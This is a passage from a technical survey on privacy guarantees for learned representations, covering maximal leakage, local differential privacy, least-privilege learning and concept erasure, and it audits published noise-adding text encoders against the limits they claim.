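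This method works better for a survey question with a few possible answers than for an eraser, whose input X has far too many values to list. To apply the formula to S directly, the designer would need to know P(z|s), which depends on how the representations are distributed within each group.

### What the engineer can calculate

The measures differ in how much the engineer has to know besides the mechanism.

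| Guarantee | What the engineer must know besides the mechanism |
|---|---|
| L(X→Z), or LDP for X | Which inputs are possible |
| PML or LIP for X | How common each input is |
| L(S→Z), or LDP for S | How common each input is within each concept group |
| PML or LIP for S | The same, and the size of each group |
| I(S;Z) | The same, and the size of each group |

Only the guarantees in the first row need no data. The engineer can certify the quantities in the other rows by proving a bound that holds for every distribution of X. The choice of bound greatly affects how much noise is needed. Suppose a representation has 768 coordinates, each clipped to the range from −1 to 1, and the engineer adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each one. The aim is to certify that the maximal leakage about a binary concept is at most 0.1 nats, which limits any classifier to a balanced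 accuracy of 55.3%.

The first route is to bound L(X→Z), since L(S→Z) can't exceed it. Each coordinate has a range of 2, so it contributes log[1 + 2/(σ√(2π))], and the contributions add up:

768 · log(1 + 0.798/σ) = 0.1.

The solution is σ ≈ 6,130.

The second route uses the fact that L(S→Z) for a binary concept is log(1 + TV), where TV is the total variation between the two groups' outputs. To keep the leakage at 0.1 nats, TV must be at most e^0.1 − 1, or 0.105. Each group's output distribution is an average over its inputs, so TV can't exceed the largest total variation between the outputs for any two inputs. The two inputs that are furthest apart are opposite corners of the box, at a distance of 2√768, or about 55.4. Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, so only the noise along the line between the corners matters. The total variation between two Gaussian distributions at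 this distance is

2Φ(√768/σ) − 1,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Setting this equal to 0.105 gives σ ≈ 210.

A third route uses mutual information. When the groups are equally large, Pinsker's inequality guarantees a TV of at most 0.105 if the mutual information is at most 0.105²/2, or 0.0055 nats. For this noise, I(X;Z) is at most 384 · log(1 + 1/σ²), and setting this bound equal to 0.0055 gives σ ≈ 264. The bound holds for every distribution of X, so the limit on balanced accuracy applies whatever the groups' real sizes.

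| Quantity that the engineer bounds | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|
| Maximal leakage from X, L(X→Z) | 6,130 |
| Mutual information, I(X;Z), for every distribution of X | 264 |
| Total variation between any two inputs | 210 |

All three certificates cover every binary concept, and none requires any data. The first requires 29 times as much noise as the third because it also covers every other function of X, including those with a huge number of values. A binary concept leaks most when its two groups are at opposite corners, and the distance between those corners grows with the square root of the number of coordinates. A target with many values can leak through each coordinate separately, so L(X→Z) grows in proportion to the number of coordinates. The ratio between the two noise levels is therefore about √768, or 28.

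At a σ of 210, L(X→Z) is 2.9 nats, so an adversary guessing which of a million texts produced a vector might raise their chance of success from one in a million to as much as 18 in a million. At a σ of 6,130, the limit is 1.1 in a million. A company that only wants to hide gender has no reason to use the larger σ.

Concepts with a few values fall in between. If the total variation between any two of k groups is at most 0.105, balanced accuracy is at most [1 + 0.105(k − 1)]/k. For six religious labels, a σ of 210 therefore limits any classifier to a balanced accuracy of 25.4%, compared with 16.7% for blind guessing.

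A bound on total variation alone would allow an eraser like channel A to expose one person in ten completely. But because the engineer knows the noise is Gaussian, they can calculate how often very revealing outputs occur. With σ = 210, the mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-LDP for every concept, with ε = 1 and δ of about 8 in a million.

The engineer can reduce the noise further by limiting the length of the whole vector instead of the size of each coordinate. If most coordinates are around 0.3 in size, a typical vector has a length of about 8.3, compared with 27.7 at a corner. Shortening every longer vector to 8.3 allows a σ of 63 with the same limit on accuracy. This noise is still about 200 times as large as a typical coordinate.

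## Can one guarantee cover every attribute at once?

An eraser protects only the concept its designer chose, but an adversary may want a different one. *Variational Leakage* (Atashin, Gündüz and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a designer who hides gender while the adversary wants to learn the person's identity or the emotion on their face. A small enough bound on L(X→Z), the maximal leakage about the whole input, would cover all of these attributes, as well as any that nobody thought to label.

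Atashin and colleagues propose limiting I(X;Z) instead, which by the data processing inequality also limits the mutual information between Z and every attribute. They train an encoder to maximise I(Y;Z) − β·I(X;Z), where Y is the label to be predicted and β sets how heavily the objective penalises each nat of information about X. The encoder adds Gaussian noise of a known size, so the designer can calculate an upper bound on I(X;Z) without a probe. The bound is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's output distribution for each input and a fixed reference distribution.

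The problem with limiting what Z reveals about every attribute of X is that this also limits what Z reveals about the task label Y, which is one of those attributes.

### Least privilege and fundamental leakage

In computer security, the principle of least privilege limits every program and user to the access their job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder introduced it in 1975. Machine learning researchers later hoped to train representations that reveal what a task needs and nothing else. A user could then verify their identity by sending a company the representation of a face photo, without revealing their gender. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) defined this goal formally and proved that meeting it conflicts with usefulness.

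The first definition makes no allowance for what the label Y itself reveals about other attributes. It requires that seeing the representation Z multiply the chance of guessing any attribute other than Y by at most e^γ. Usefulness is either I(Y;Z) or the log of the factor by which Z raises the chance of guessing Y. Theorem 1 assumes that every label has a positive probability for every input, as when annotators sometimes make mistakes. Then no representation can satisfy the definition with parameter γ and have a usefulness above γ.

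Theorem 1 is unsurprising, because an attribute that matches Y for all but a few people leaks almost as much as Y does. Stadler and colleagues call the goal unnecessarily restrictive. A user who wants a prediction must accept that the company will learn it and anything that can be inferred from it.

They call this unavoidable part the fundamental leakage of the task. For an attribute S, it is the chance of guessing S correctly from Y alone. In LFWA+, a collection of 13,143 labelled face photos, the labels "attractive" and "male" have a correlation of −0.31. An attractiveness rating therefore reveals something about gender even if nothing else is disclosed.

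The second definition limits only what Z adds to the label. For every attribute S that is linked to Z only through X and Y, it requires

Pr[guess S from Z and Y] / Pr[guess S from Y] ≤ e^γ,

where both guesses are the best possible. The log of the largest such ratio is the conditional maximal leakage, L(X→Z|Y), which Issa and colleagues introduced for adversaries with side information. Here the side information is the label. For finite X and Z, the formula is

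L(X→Z|Y) = log max_y Σ_z max_x P(z|x),

where the inner maximum runs only over inputs that can have the label y.

### Why usefulness forces leakage

By Theorem 2, if every label has a positive probability for every input, a representation that satisfies the second definition with parameter γ still cannot have a usefulness above γ, even though that definition allows for fundamental leakage.

This holds because, under the assumption, learning the label never rules out any input. The inner maximum runs over all inputs for every y, so L(X→Z|Y) equals L(X→Z). By the data-processing inequality, L(X→Z) is at least L(Y→Z), which is at least as large as either measure of usefulness.

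Suppose the task is a yes/no question with equally common answers, and a classifier that uses Z answers it with 90% accuracy. Using Z raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8, so γ must be at least log 1.8, or 0.588 nats. The supremum of this factor over attributes must therefore be at least 1.8, even for an adversary who already has the label.

Local differential privacy has the same limit. ε-LDP keeps L(X→Z) at or below ε, and conditioning on the label cannot raise the leakage above L(X→Z), so every ε-LDP encoder satisfies the least-privilege guarantee with γ = ε. The encoder's usefulness is therefore also at most ε. Stadler and colleagues conclude that, under their assumption, least-privilege learning cannot sacrifice less accuracy than differential privacy, although some researchers had hoped it would.

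That conclusion is too strong, because the implication holds in only one direction. For ε = 0.2, LDP limits accuracy on a balanced yes/no task to 55%, while a least-privilege bound of 0.2 allows 61% if almost all the labels are correct. The weaker guarantee allows higher accuracy, but few users would want a service that is right 61% of the time.

### The attribute that leaks may be artificial

Theorem 2 doesn't identify which attribute leaks, and the attribute can be an odd one. Suppose half the people in a set of photos are smiling, and annotators mislabel 10% of the photos at random. Z is a single bit that correctly records whether the person is smiling. It predicts the annotators' label Y with 90% accuracy, so its usefulness is 0.588 nats. Its conditional maximal leakage is log 2, or 0.693 nats, as if it disclosed far more than the task requires.

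A version of the shattering construction doubles an adversary's chances, as log 2 implies. Let S be "error" when the annotator was wrong, and otherwise a random number from 1 to 9. An adversary who has only the label must guess among ten equally likely values and is right 10% of the time. An adversary who also has Z can identify every annotation error, and so is right in all of those cases and in one ninth of the others, or 20% of the time overall.

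This attribute depends on the annotator's mistake and a random number, and contains no further information about the person in the photo. The definition permits it because S may depend on Y as well as X. But if attributes may depend only on the photo, Z raises the chance of a correct guess by a factor of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11, compared with guessing from the label. The smile itself reaches this limit, because a guess from the label is right 90% of the time and a guess from Z is always right.

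So for attributes of the photo, leakage beyond the label is at most 0.105 nats while usefulness is 0.588, and the trade-off in Theorem 2 disappears. Knowing the label makes a difference here to the attribute that leaks most, although Stadler and colleagues interpret their proof as showing that it doesn't. With a million equally likely photos, Z raises the chance of naming the right one from 1 to 2 in a million, but an adversary who knows the label already has a chance of 1.8 in a million without Z.

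Annotation errors also explain an abrupt jump in the theorem. If Y is a fixed function of X, an encoder can release Y itself. Stadler and colleagues prove that this achieves γ = 0, because Z then contains no information beyond the label. But if annotators make one mistake in a thousand, the conditional maximal leakage of the smile bit returns to log 2. For attributes of the photo alone, the leakage beyond the label is only 0.001 nats, and it shrinks smoothly to zero as the mistakes disappear.

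(Deterministic labels don't generally rescue the first definition. Stadler and colleagues note that Theorem 1 still holds as long as two different inputs can share a label.)

### What attacks on face representations found

Stadler and colleagues tested for leakage about ordinary attributes. They used 12 yes/no labels from LFWA+, such as "smiling" and "oval face", choosing labels that annotators might disagree on. For each label, they trained a network with three convolutional layers to predict it and took the last layer's output as Z. They then tried to infer each of the other attributes from Z, and repeated every experiment five times.

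Two adversaries tried to guess each attribute. One had only the task label and guessed the attribute value that most often accompanied it. The other also had Z and trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of decision trees, with 50 trees. Both learned from about 2,600 photos that the network had not been trained on. The difference between their scores, on a log scale, estimates how much Z reveals about the attribute beyond what the label reveals.

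For every task, the representation helped the adversary guess at least one attribute more than it helped with the task. Networks trained to detect smiles helped the adversary guess whether someone was white, and those trained to recognise oval faces revealed gender.

Stadler and colleagues then tried to censor the attribute that leaked most for each task. They used gradient reversal, which trains the network to defeat a classifier that predicts the attribute. The censored attribute leaked less, but another attribute leaked more, and in every case the leakage of some attribute still exceeded the representation's usefulness. They call this a "whack-a-mole" effect. Results were similar for a larger network, for hospital records and for users who send training gradients instead of representations. They used a different censoring method on census data, where the task was predicting income, and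 leakage exceeded usefulness for two of the four sensitive attributes.

A successful attack can disprove a bound. If the random forest raises the chance of guessing gender to 1.2 times what is possible from the label alone, then, sampling error aside, the representation can't satisfy the guarantee for any γ below log 1.2, or 0.182 nats. As with any probe, a failed attack can't confirm a bound, although Stadler and colleagues describe their adversaries as the best possible.

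Unlike the theorem, the attacks show that ordinary training leaks attributes people care about, but they don't show that this is unavoidable. Each run censored only one attribute, so a better method might hide all eleven at once, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, found that such leakage depends heavily on how much the model releases. They showed photos to three vision-language models and asked whether each photo contained a particular kind of object. They then trained linear probes on the models' logits (the scores a model gives each candidate for the next word) to predict whether the photo contained a person when the question was about something else.

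| What the probe could see | Accuracy at detecting a person |
|---|---|
| The logits for "yes" and "no" | 50% |
| Several dozen logits | 73–84% |
| Several hundred logits | 90–92% |
| Several hundred logits, but only the top 20 values for each answer | 58–62% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The last row imitates commercial services that show users the 20 highest logits. The first row resembles the smile bit, since the release contains little more than the answer. The maximal leakage of two finely graded logits is still large, so it would not indicate how little the probe found.

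### Limiting what the adversary may want

Stadler and colleagues suggest that a weaker definition might protect only attributes that an efficient algorithm can identify. They leave this to future work because it would need different mathematics.

Limiting the number of values an attribute can take doesn't help if the definition doesn't account for fundamental leakage. The earlier certificate, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 210, covers every binary concept. A yes/no task is also a binary concept, so the certificate limits accuracy on the task to about 55%. To avoid this limit, the guarantee must exempt whatever the label reveals.

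Alternatively, the designer can list the attributes that matter. Erasing them one at a time is not enough, even if each erasure is perfect. If two attributes are independent fair bits, a release that reveals only whether they match is independent of each, yet anyone who knows one can work out the other from the release. The designer should therefore treat the combination of attributes as a single concept. Eleven yes/no attributes have up to 2,048 combinations, and perfectly erasing the combination can keep at most the information left in X once all eleven are known.

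The theorem allows one named concept to be erased. If men and women smile equally often and annotators make the same mistakes for both, the smile bit reveals nothing about gender, whether or not the adversary has the label. The bit's conditional maximal leakage is still log 2.

A conflict does arise when the concept and the task are related. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of fundamental leakage to a single named concept. Its main example uses 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to hide is whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

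Suppose Z reveals nothing about the tube beyond the diagnosis. Among images with the same diagnosis, Z then has the same distribution with and without a tube. The two tube groups can differ only because one contains more collapsed lungs:

P(z|S=1) − P(z|S=0) = 0.77 · [P(z|Y=1) − P(z|Y=0)].

Perfect erasure makes the left side zero for every z, so the right side must also be zero, which means Z carries no information about the diagnosis. A useful representation can be independent of the tube or add no information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis gives, but not both.

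The choice makes a large difference to a certificate. A representation that releases the exact diagnosis and nothing else fully meets the least-privilege standard, because the diagnosis here is the label. Yet its maximal leakage about the tube is log 1.77, or 0.57 nats out of a possible 0.69, and an adversary can detect tubes with 89% balanced accuracy.

He and colleagues tested both aims with linear erasers on vectors from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. They compared ordinary LEACE with a variant that equalises the tube groups' averages within each diagnosis. The scores below are the probability that a random positive image ranks above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Detecting tubes from the diagnosis alone scores 0.886.

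| | No erasure | LEACE | LEACE within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a tube from the vector alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Detecting a tube among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung with a linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |

The second row shows that the vectors still disclose something beyond the diagnosis after LEACE, which an auditor could miss by comparing only LEACE's 0.804 with the 0.886 available from the diagnosis. LEACE also made the vectors much less useful to linear classifiers, while the variant preserved most of their usefulness and left about the same leakage within each diagnosis. Both methods guarantee protection only against linear attackers on the data used to fit them, and the strongest attacks in the study were nonlinear.

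## What happened when privacy guarantees were tested on learned representations?

ε-LDP limits any classifier's balanced accuracy on a binary concept to e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 51.2% for ε = 0.05 and 99.97% for ε = 8. Several groups have added noise to text representations, stated an ε and then attacked the result, so we can compare the limit with what attackers achieved.

Task accuracy is a second check. The same limit applies to accuracy on a balanced yes/no task, so a reported accuracy above that limit means the guarantee is false.

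### BERT vectors with an ε of 0.05

Lyu, He and Li (2020), in *Differentially Private Representation for NLP*, considered a phone that turns a text into a vector with the language model BERT and sends it to a server, while an eavesdropper tries to infer the writer's age and gender. The phone first rescales the vector's coordinates to run from 0 to 1, then adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to each one. The smallest ε they tried was 0.05.

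| | Online reviews | Blog posts |
|---|---|---|
| Attack accuracy without noise | 65.3% | 66.1% |
| Attack accuracy with ε = 0.05 | 61.6% | 50.3% |
| Always naming the larger group | 63.6% | 53.0% |
| Task accuracy without noise | 85.5% | 97.1% |
| Task accuracy with ε = 0.05 | 85.7% | 96.7% |

The attack figures are averages across age and gender. The tasks were to identify a review's sentiment and a blog post's topic. By these figures, the noise removed everything the attacker could use and barely reduced performance on the tasks.

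Lyu and colleagues defined ε for texts that differ in a single word. Two reviews that differ in 50 words have an ε of 2.5, which allows an attacker 92% accuracy.

The noise was also miscalculated. Maheshwari, Denis and colleagues (2022), in *Fair NLP Models with Differentially Private Text Encoders*, point out that Laplace noise of scale 1/ε is enough only if the absolute differences between the coordinates of any two vectors add up to at most 1. Limiting each coordinate to the range from 0 to 1 doesn't ensure this. The vectors (0, 1, 1, …, 1) and (1, 0, 0, …, 0) differ by 1 in every coordinate, so their total difference equals the number of coordinates. The stated ε must therefore be multiplied by that number, which is 768 for the standard BERT model. An ε of 0.05 becomes 38.4, which raises the limit on attackers' success to almost exactly 100%. Maheshwari and colleagues call the resulting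 guarantees essentially void, and found the same mistake in a later paper by Plant and colleagues.

The noise could still have protected people, because ε is a poor measure of how much protection it gives. At ε = 0.05, the noise has a scale of 20, while each coordinate varies by at most 1. Even if two vectors differ as much as possible in every coordinate, the total variation distance between their noisy versions is only about 0.51, so no attacker could exceed a balanced accuracy of about 75% on any binary concept, whatever the encoder does.

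But the same calculation casts doubt on the experiment. The most common blog topic made up 34% of the test posts. If the total variation between any two topics is at most 0.51, a classifier's accuracy can be at most 0.34 + 0.51 × 0.66, or about 68%, but Lyu and colleagues report 96.7%. The vectors they tested must have carried less noise than their algorithm specifies, so the attack results are weak evidence about that algorithm. Another of their results also suggests that the vectors had too little noise. Masking half the words in each post lowered accuracy by 6 points, whereas noise twenty times as large as the signal supposedly lowered it by less than half a point.

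### Errors in other proofs

ADePT, a text-rewriting system published in 2021, had a similar problem to the one in Lyu and colleagues' work. It encodes a text as a vector, adds Laplace noise and decodes the result. Habernal (2021), in *When differential privacy meets NLP*, proved that it is not differentially private. ADePT sets the noise according to a limit on the vector's Euclidean length, but Laplace noise has to match the sum of the absolute changes in the coordinates. With n coordinates, that sum can be √n times the Euclidean distance. Habernal puts the error at a factor of at least 6 for a very small encoder, and with 768 coordinates it would be about 28. By Habernal's calculation, the share of texts left without the promised protection could easily reach 100%.

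A follow-up, *How reparametrization trick broke differentially-private text representation learning* (2022), confirmed by experiment that ADePT's privacy loss rises sharply as the dimension grows. It also showed that another published method has infinite privacy loss in any dimension.

*DP-Rewrite* (2022) notes that outsiders could not empirically test the privacy claims of ADePT or a later system, DP-VAE, because neither came with published code. *DP-BART for Privatized Text Rewriting under Local Differential Privacy* (2023) describes DP-VAE's performance as surprisingly high for such strict privacy. Given the blog-post figures above, that performance deserves attention, though it does not prove an error.

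### FEDERATE: a valid proof with a large ε

Maheshwari and colleagues corrected the noise in their own method, FEDERATE. It divides each vector by the sum of its absolute coordinates, so that the absolute differences between the coordinates of any two vectors add up to at most 2, and adds Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to each coordinate. This satisfies ε-LDP for any two texts. FEDERATE also trains the encoder against an adversary that tries to predict the sensitive attribute.

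The experiments used tweets and online biographies. For the tweets, the task was to classify sentiment and the concept to erase was race, with dialect as a proxy. For the biographies, the task was to identify the person's occupation from 28 options and the concept was gender. The attacker was a small neural network trained on the released vectors.

| | Limit implied by ε | Race attack | Sentiment accuracy | Gender attack | Occupation accuracy |
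|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | None | 86.6% | 72.1% | 75.9% | 79.3% |
| ε = 8 | 99.97% | 56.9% | 74.9% | 54.4% | 64.8% |
| ε = 12 | 99.9994% | 53.3% | 75.3% | 57.0% | 75.0% |
| ε = 16 | 99.99999% | 62.0% | 75.6% | 57.9% | 77.9% |

The attacks were far less successful than the theorem allows. Proving a limit of 57% would require an ε of about 0.28, but the smallest value in these experiments was 8. The protection against this attacker is real, but it is an empirical result, like the failure of any other probe.

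ε also doesn't predict the attack's success well. Doubling ε from 8 to 16 raised the gender attack's success by 3.5 points, while the race attack's success fell before it rose. Maheshwari and colleagues say that ε generally correlates well with leakage. That fits somewhat better with their results for noise without the adversary, where the race attack's success rose from 60.6% to 67.7%.

The same ε can allow such different outcomes because of the encoder's geometry. Suppose ε = 8, so the noise has a scale of 0.25. An encoder could record a person's group as +1 or −1 in a single coordinate and leave the rest at zero. An attacker would then identify the group with 99.1% accuracy. If the encoder spread the same total difference evenly over 768 coordinates, the best possible attacker would reach only about 56%. Both encoders meet the same guarantee. FEDERATE's results resemble those of the second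 encoder, but the proof does not require this.

The noise provided protection that adversarial training alone did not. Without noise, adversarial training left race recoverable with 88.1% accuracy, slightly higher than with no protection. Elazar and Goldberg had seen a similar failure on tweets. In the biographies, the method lowered occupation accuracy by 1.4 points at ε = 16 and by 14.5 points at ε = 8.

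### DP-Forward and the film reviews

*DP-Forward* (Du, Yue and colleagues, 2023) adds Gaussian noise to the vectors inside BERT, both during fine-tuning and when people later use the model. It scales each representation to length 1, so that any two are at most 2 apart, and sets δ to 0.00001.

The attribute attack used a three-layer neural network to infer a film's genre from the vector of a review. The network was trained on 20,000 reviews from one collection and tested on 3,300 from another.

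| | Genre identified correctly | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 68.7% | 91.8% |
| Noise only on training gradients (DP-SGD) | 53.6% | 87.6% |
| DP-Forward, noise on the final vector | 27.6% | 90.6% |

Du and colleagues give a central ε of about 8 for both private methods. For DP-Forward, they obtain this value by assuming that someone shuffles the noisy vectors of many users, which hides who sent which. The genre attacker sees one person's vector, so the local ε is what matters, and it must be larger. Sentiment accuracy gives a rough idea of how much larger. It was 88.7% at a translated central ε of only 1, already above the 87.4% that Du and colleagues report at a local ε of 8. Even a local ε of 8 would allow an attacker to tell four equally common genres apart with 99.9% accuracy, so the stated ε implies no useful limit here.

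The attack was also weak. Against DP-Forward, the network predicted "action" for almost every review. Action was the most common genre in its training data, but apparently not in the test data. The success rates for the separate genres imply that about 34% of the test reviews were of comedies, so always guessing "comedy" would have been more accurate than the attack. The network may have settled on one genre because there was no signal to find, or because it failed to learn from noisy data.

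Sentiment accuracy can again be used to check the noise. With Gaussian noise and vectors at most 2 apart, accuracy on a balanced yes/no question is at most Φ(1/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier. Du and colleagues report sentiment accuracy for several local values of ε, and their formula gives the σ each one requires.

| Local ε | Reported sentiment accuracy | Highest possible with the required noise | Highest possible with half that noise |
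|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55.2% | 52.8% | 55.7% |
| 1 | 60.2% | 55.3% | 60.6% |
| 2 | 66.9% | 59.9% | 69.2% |
| 4 | 77.4% | 67.8% | 82.2% |
| 8 | 87.4% | 79.7% | 95.2% |

Every reported figure exceeds what the required noise permits. The test set has only 872 reviews, so chance could explain the first row, but not the last three. The figures for a second set of 25,000 reviews also exceed the limit at every ε. All the results would be possible with half the noise, which would follow from assuming that the vectors are at most 1 apart instead of 2. The paper's figure for the noise variance at ε = 8, about 0.6, supports this explanation, because a maximum distance of 2 requires about 1.44. Halving the noise raises a claimed ε of 8 to about 19.

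The theorem is still sound, but this means an auditor has to check the code as well as the proof. The comparison also shows that ε can greatly understate the protection. The noise required for ε = 8 would limit every attacker on a binary concept to 80% accuracy, whereas the limit implied by ε alone is 99.97%.

### Newer tests on embeddings

Much of the recent work uses a weaker guarantee called metric differential privacy. It replaces e^ε with e^(ε·d), where d is the distance between the two inputs, so similar texts become hard to tell apart while very different ones may remain easy to distinguish. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) applies this to vectors of length 1, which can be up to 2 apart, so the exponent can reach 2ε. In its experiments, attackers reconstructed little of the text even at ε = 75. The guarantee doesn't explain that result, because at this ε it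 allows one text to produce an output up to e^150 times as often as another.

Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, come closest to concept erasure. The user lists the words that express a private concept. Their method, SPARSE, then works as follows:

1. Take sentences that contain those words, and make copies with the words removed.
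2. Train a classifier to tell the embeddings of the two versions apart, using as few coordinates as possible.
3. Add most of the noise to the coordinates that the classifier relied on.

SPARSE was tested on clinical notes, among other texts, against an attack that tries to reconstruct the original text from its embedding. Without noise, the attack recovered 88% of the words that revealed a patient's sex. With ε = 10, SPARSE reduced this to 28%, and ordinary noise with the same ε to 43%. On a standard test of sentence similarity, the score fell from 74.3 to 65.3 with SPARSE and to 60.7 with ordinary noise.

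Sex may still be predictable from the embeddings despite the 28% recovery rate. Guessing between male and female would be right about half the time without the embedding. The attack tries to write out the whole note, so its failure at the relevant word is weak evidence of how well a classifier trained to predict sex would do. The choice of attacker mattered even within the paper. On the sentence-similarity texts with ε = 5, the attack that was strongest on unprotected embeddings recovered 4.3% of the sensitive words, while a simple network that predicts which words are present recovered 17.6%.

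The formal guarantee is also weaker than that of ordinary noise, although Tsai and colleagues call the two comparable. SPARSE measures distance in units of the noise in each coordinate. A coordinate that the classifier ignored can receive a thousandth as much noise as one with a weight of 1, so a difference there counts a thousand times as much. With ε = 10, a difference of 0.01 in such a coordinate allows a ratio of e^100. If sex affects a coordinate that the method overlooked, the theorem offers no protection. A patient's sex may also be obvious from a diagnosis that isn't on the user's list.

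The broadest test of whether ε predicts leakage comes from Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*, who audited six systems that rewrite texts under local differential privacy. An attacker saw the output and two candidate originals, and had to pick the right one. From the success rate over 10,000 trials, they calculated the smallest ε consistent with the result. (Even an attacker who is always right can only prove an ε of about 7.5 with that many trials.)

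Systems with the same stated ε leaked very different amounts. ADePT and DP-BART, which add noise to a vector for the whole sentence, had a measured ε near zero when the attacker saw the rewritten text, even for a stated ε of 1,000 or more. Systems that choose each word at random leaked much more, partly because their stated ε is per word, so a 20-word sentence has a total of 20ε.

When the attacker saw the noisy vectors inside ADePT and DP-BART instead of the generated text, it could identify the original almost every time at the largest values of ε. The poor quality of the decoder's text had obscured the input. With DP-BART, raising ε from 1,000 to 2,500 even made the text harder to trace, because the decoder produced memorised phrases. A company that releases the vectors doesn't get this protection, so an audit of the text would understate its privacy risk.

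Li and colleagues also measured gender prediction on online reviews, with ε between 250 and 2,500. The systems that preserved sentiment best protected gender least. The researchers trained the gender classifier on rewritten reviews but tested it on original ones, so its score doesn't show how well an attacker could infer a reviewer's gender from a rewritten review. Even the smallest ε, 250, is too large to set a practical limit on such inference.

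*SpliTEE* (2026) adds differentially private noise to the intermediate values that a language model sends to an untrusted processor. Even after training on noisy data, an attacker recovered the prompt barely better than by guessing common words. But the noisy values could still reveal the author's gender even if the prompt can't be recovered. *VoxGuard* (2025) defines privacy for a named attribute of a speaker, such as gender or accent. Its strict definition requires similar outputs when only that attribute changes, which is close to LDP for the concept. However, *VoxGuard* evaluates this with attacks, which give only a lower bound on ε.

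None of these studies combines a valid, non-trivial limit for a named concept with an attack on that concept. Some of the DP-Forward experiments used values of ε small enough to give a non-trivial limit, but Du and colleagues measured only task accuracy in those experiments, and sentiment prediction was already close to guessing at ε = 0.5. There appear to be no published tests of maximal leakage or pointwise maximal leakage on language model representations.
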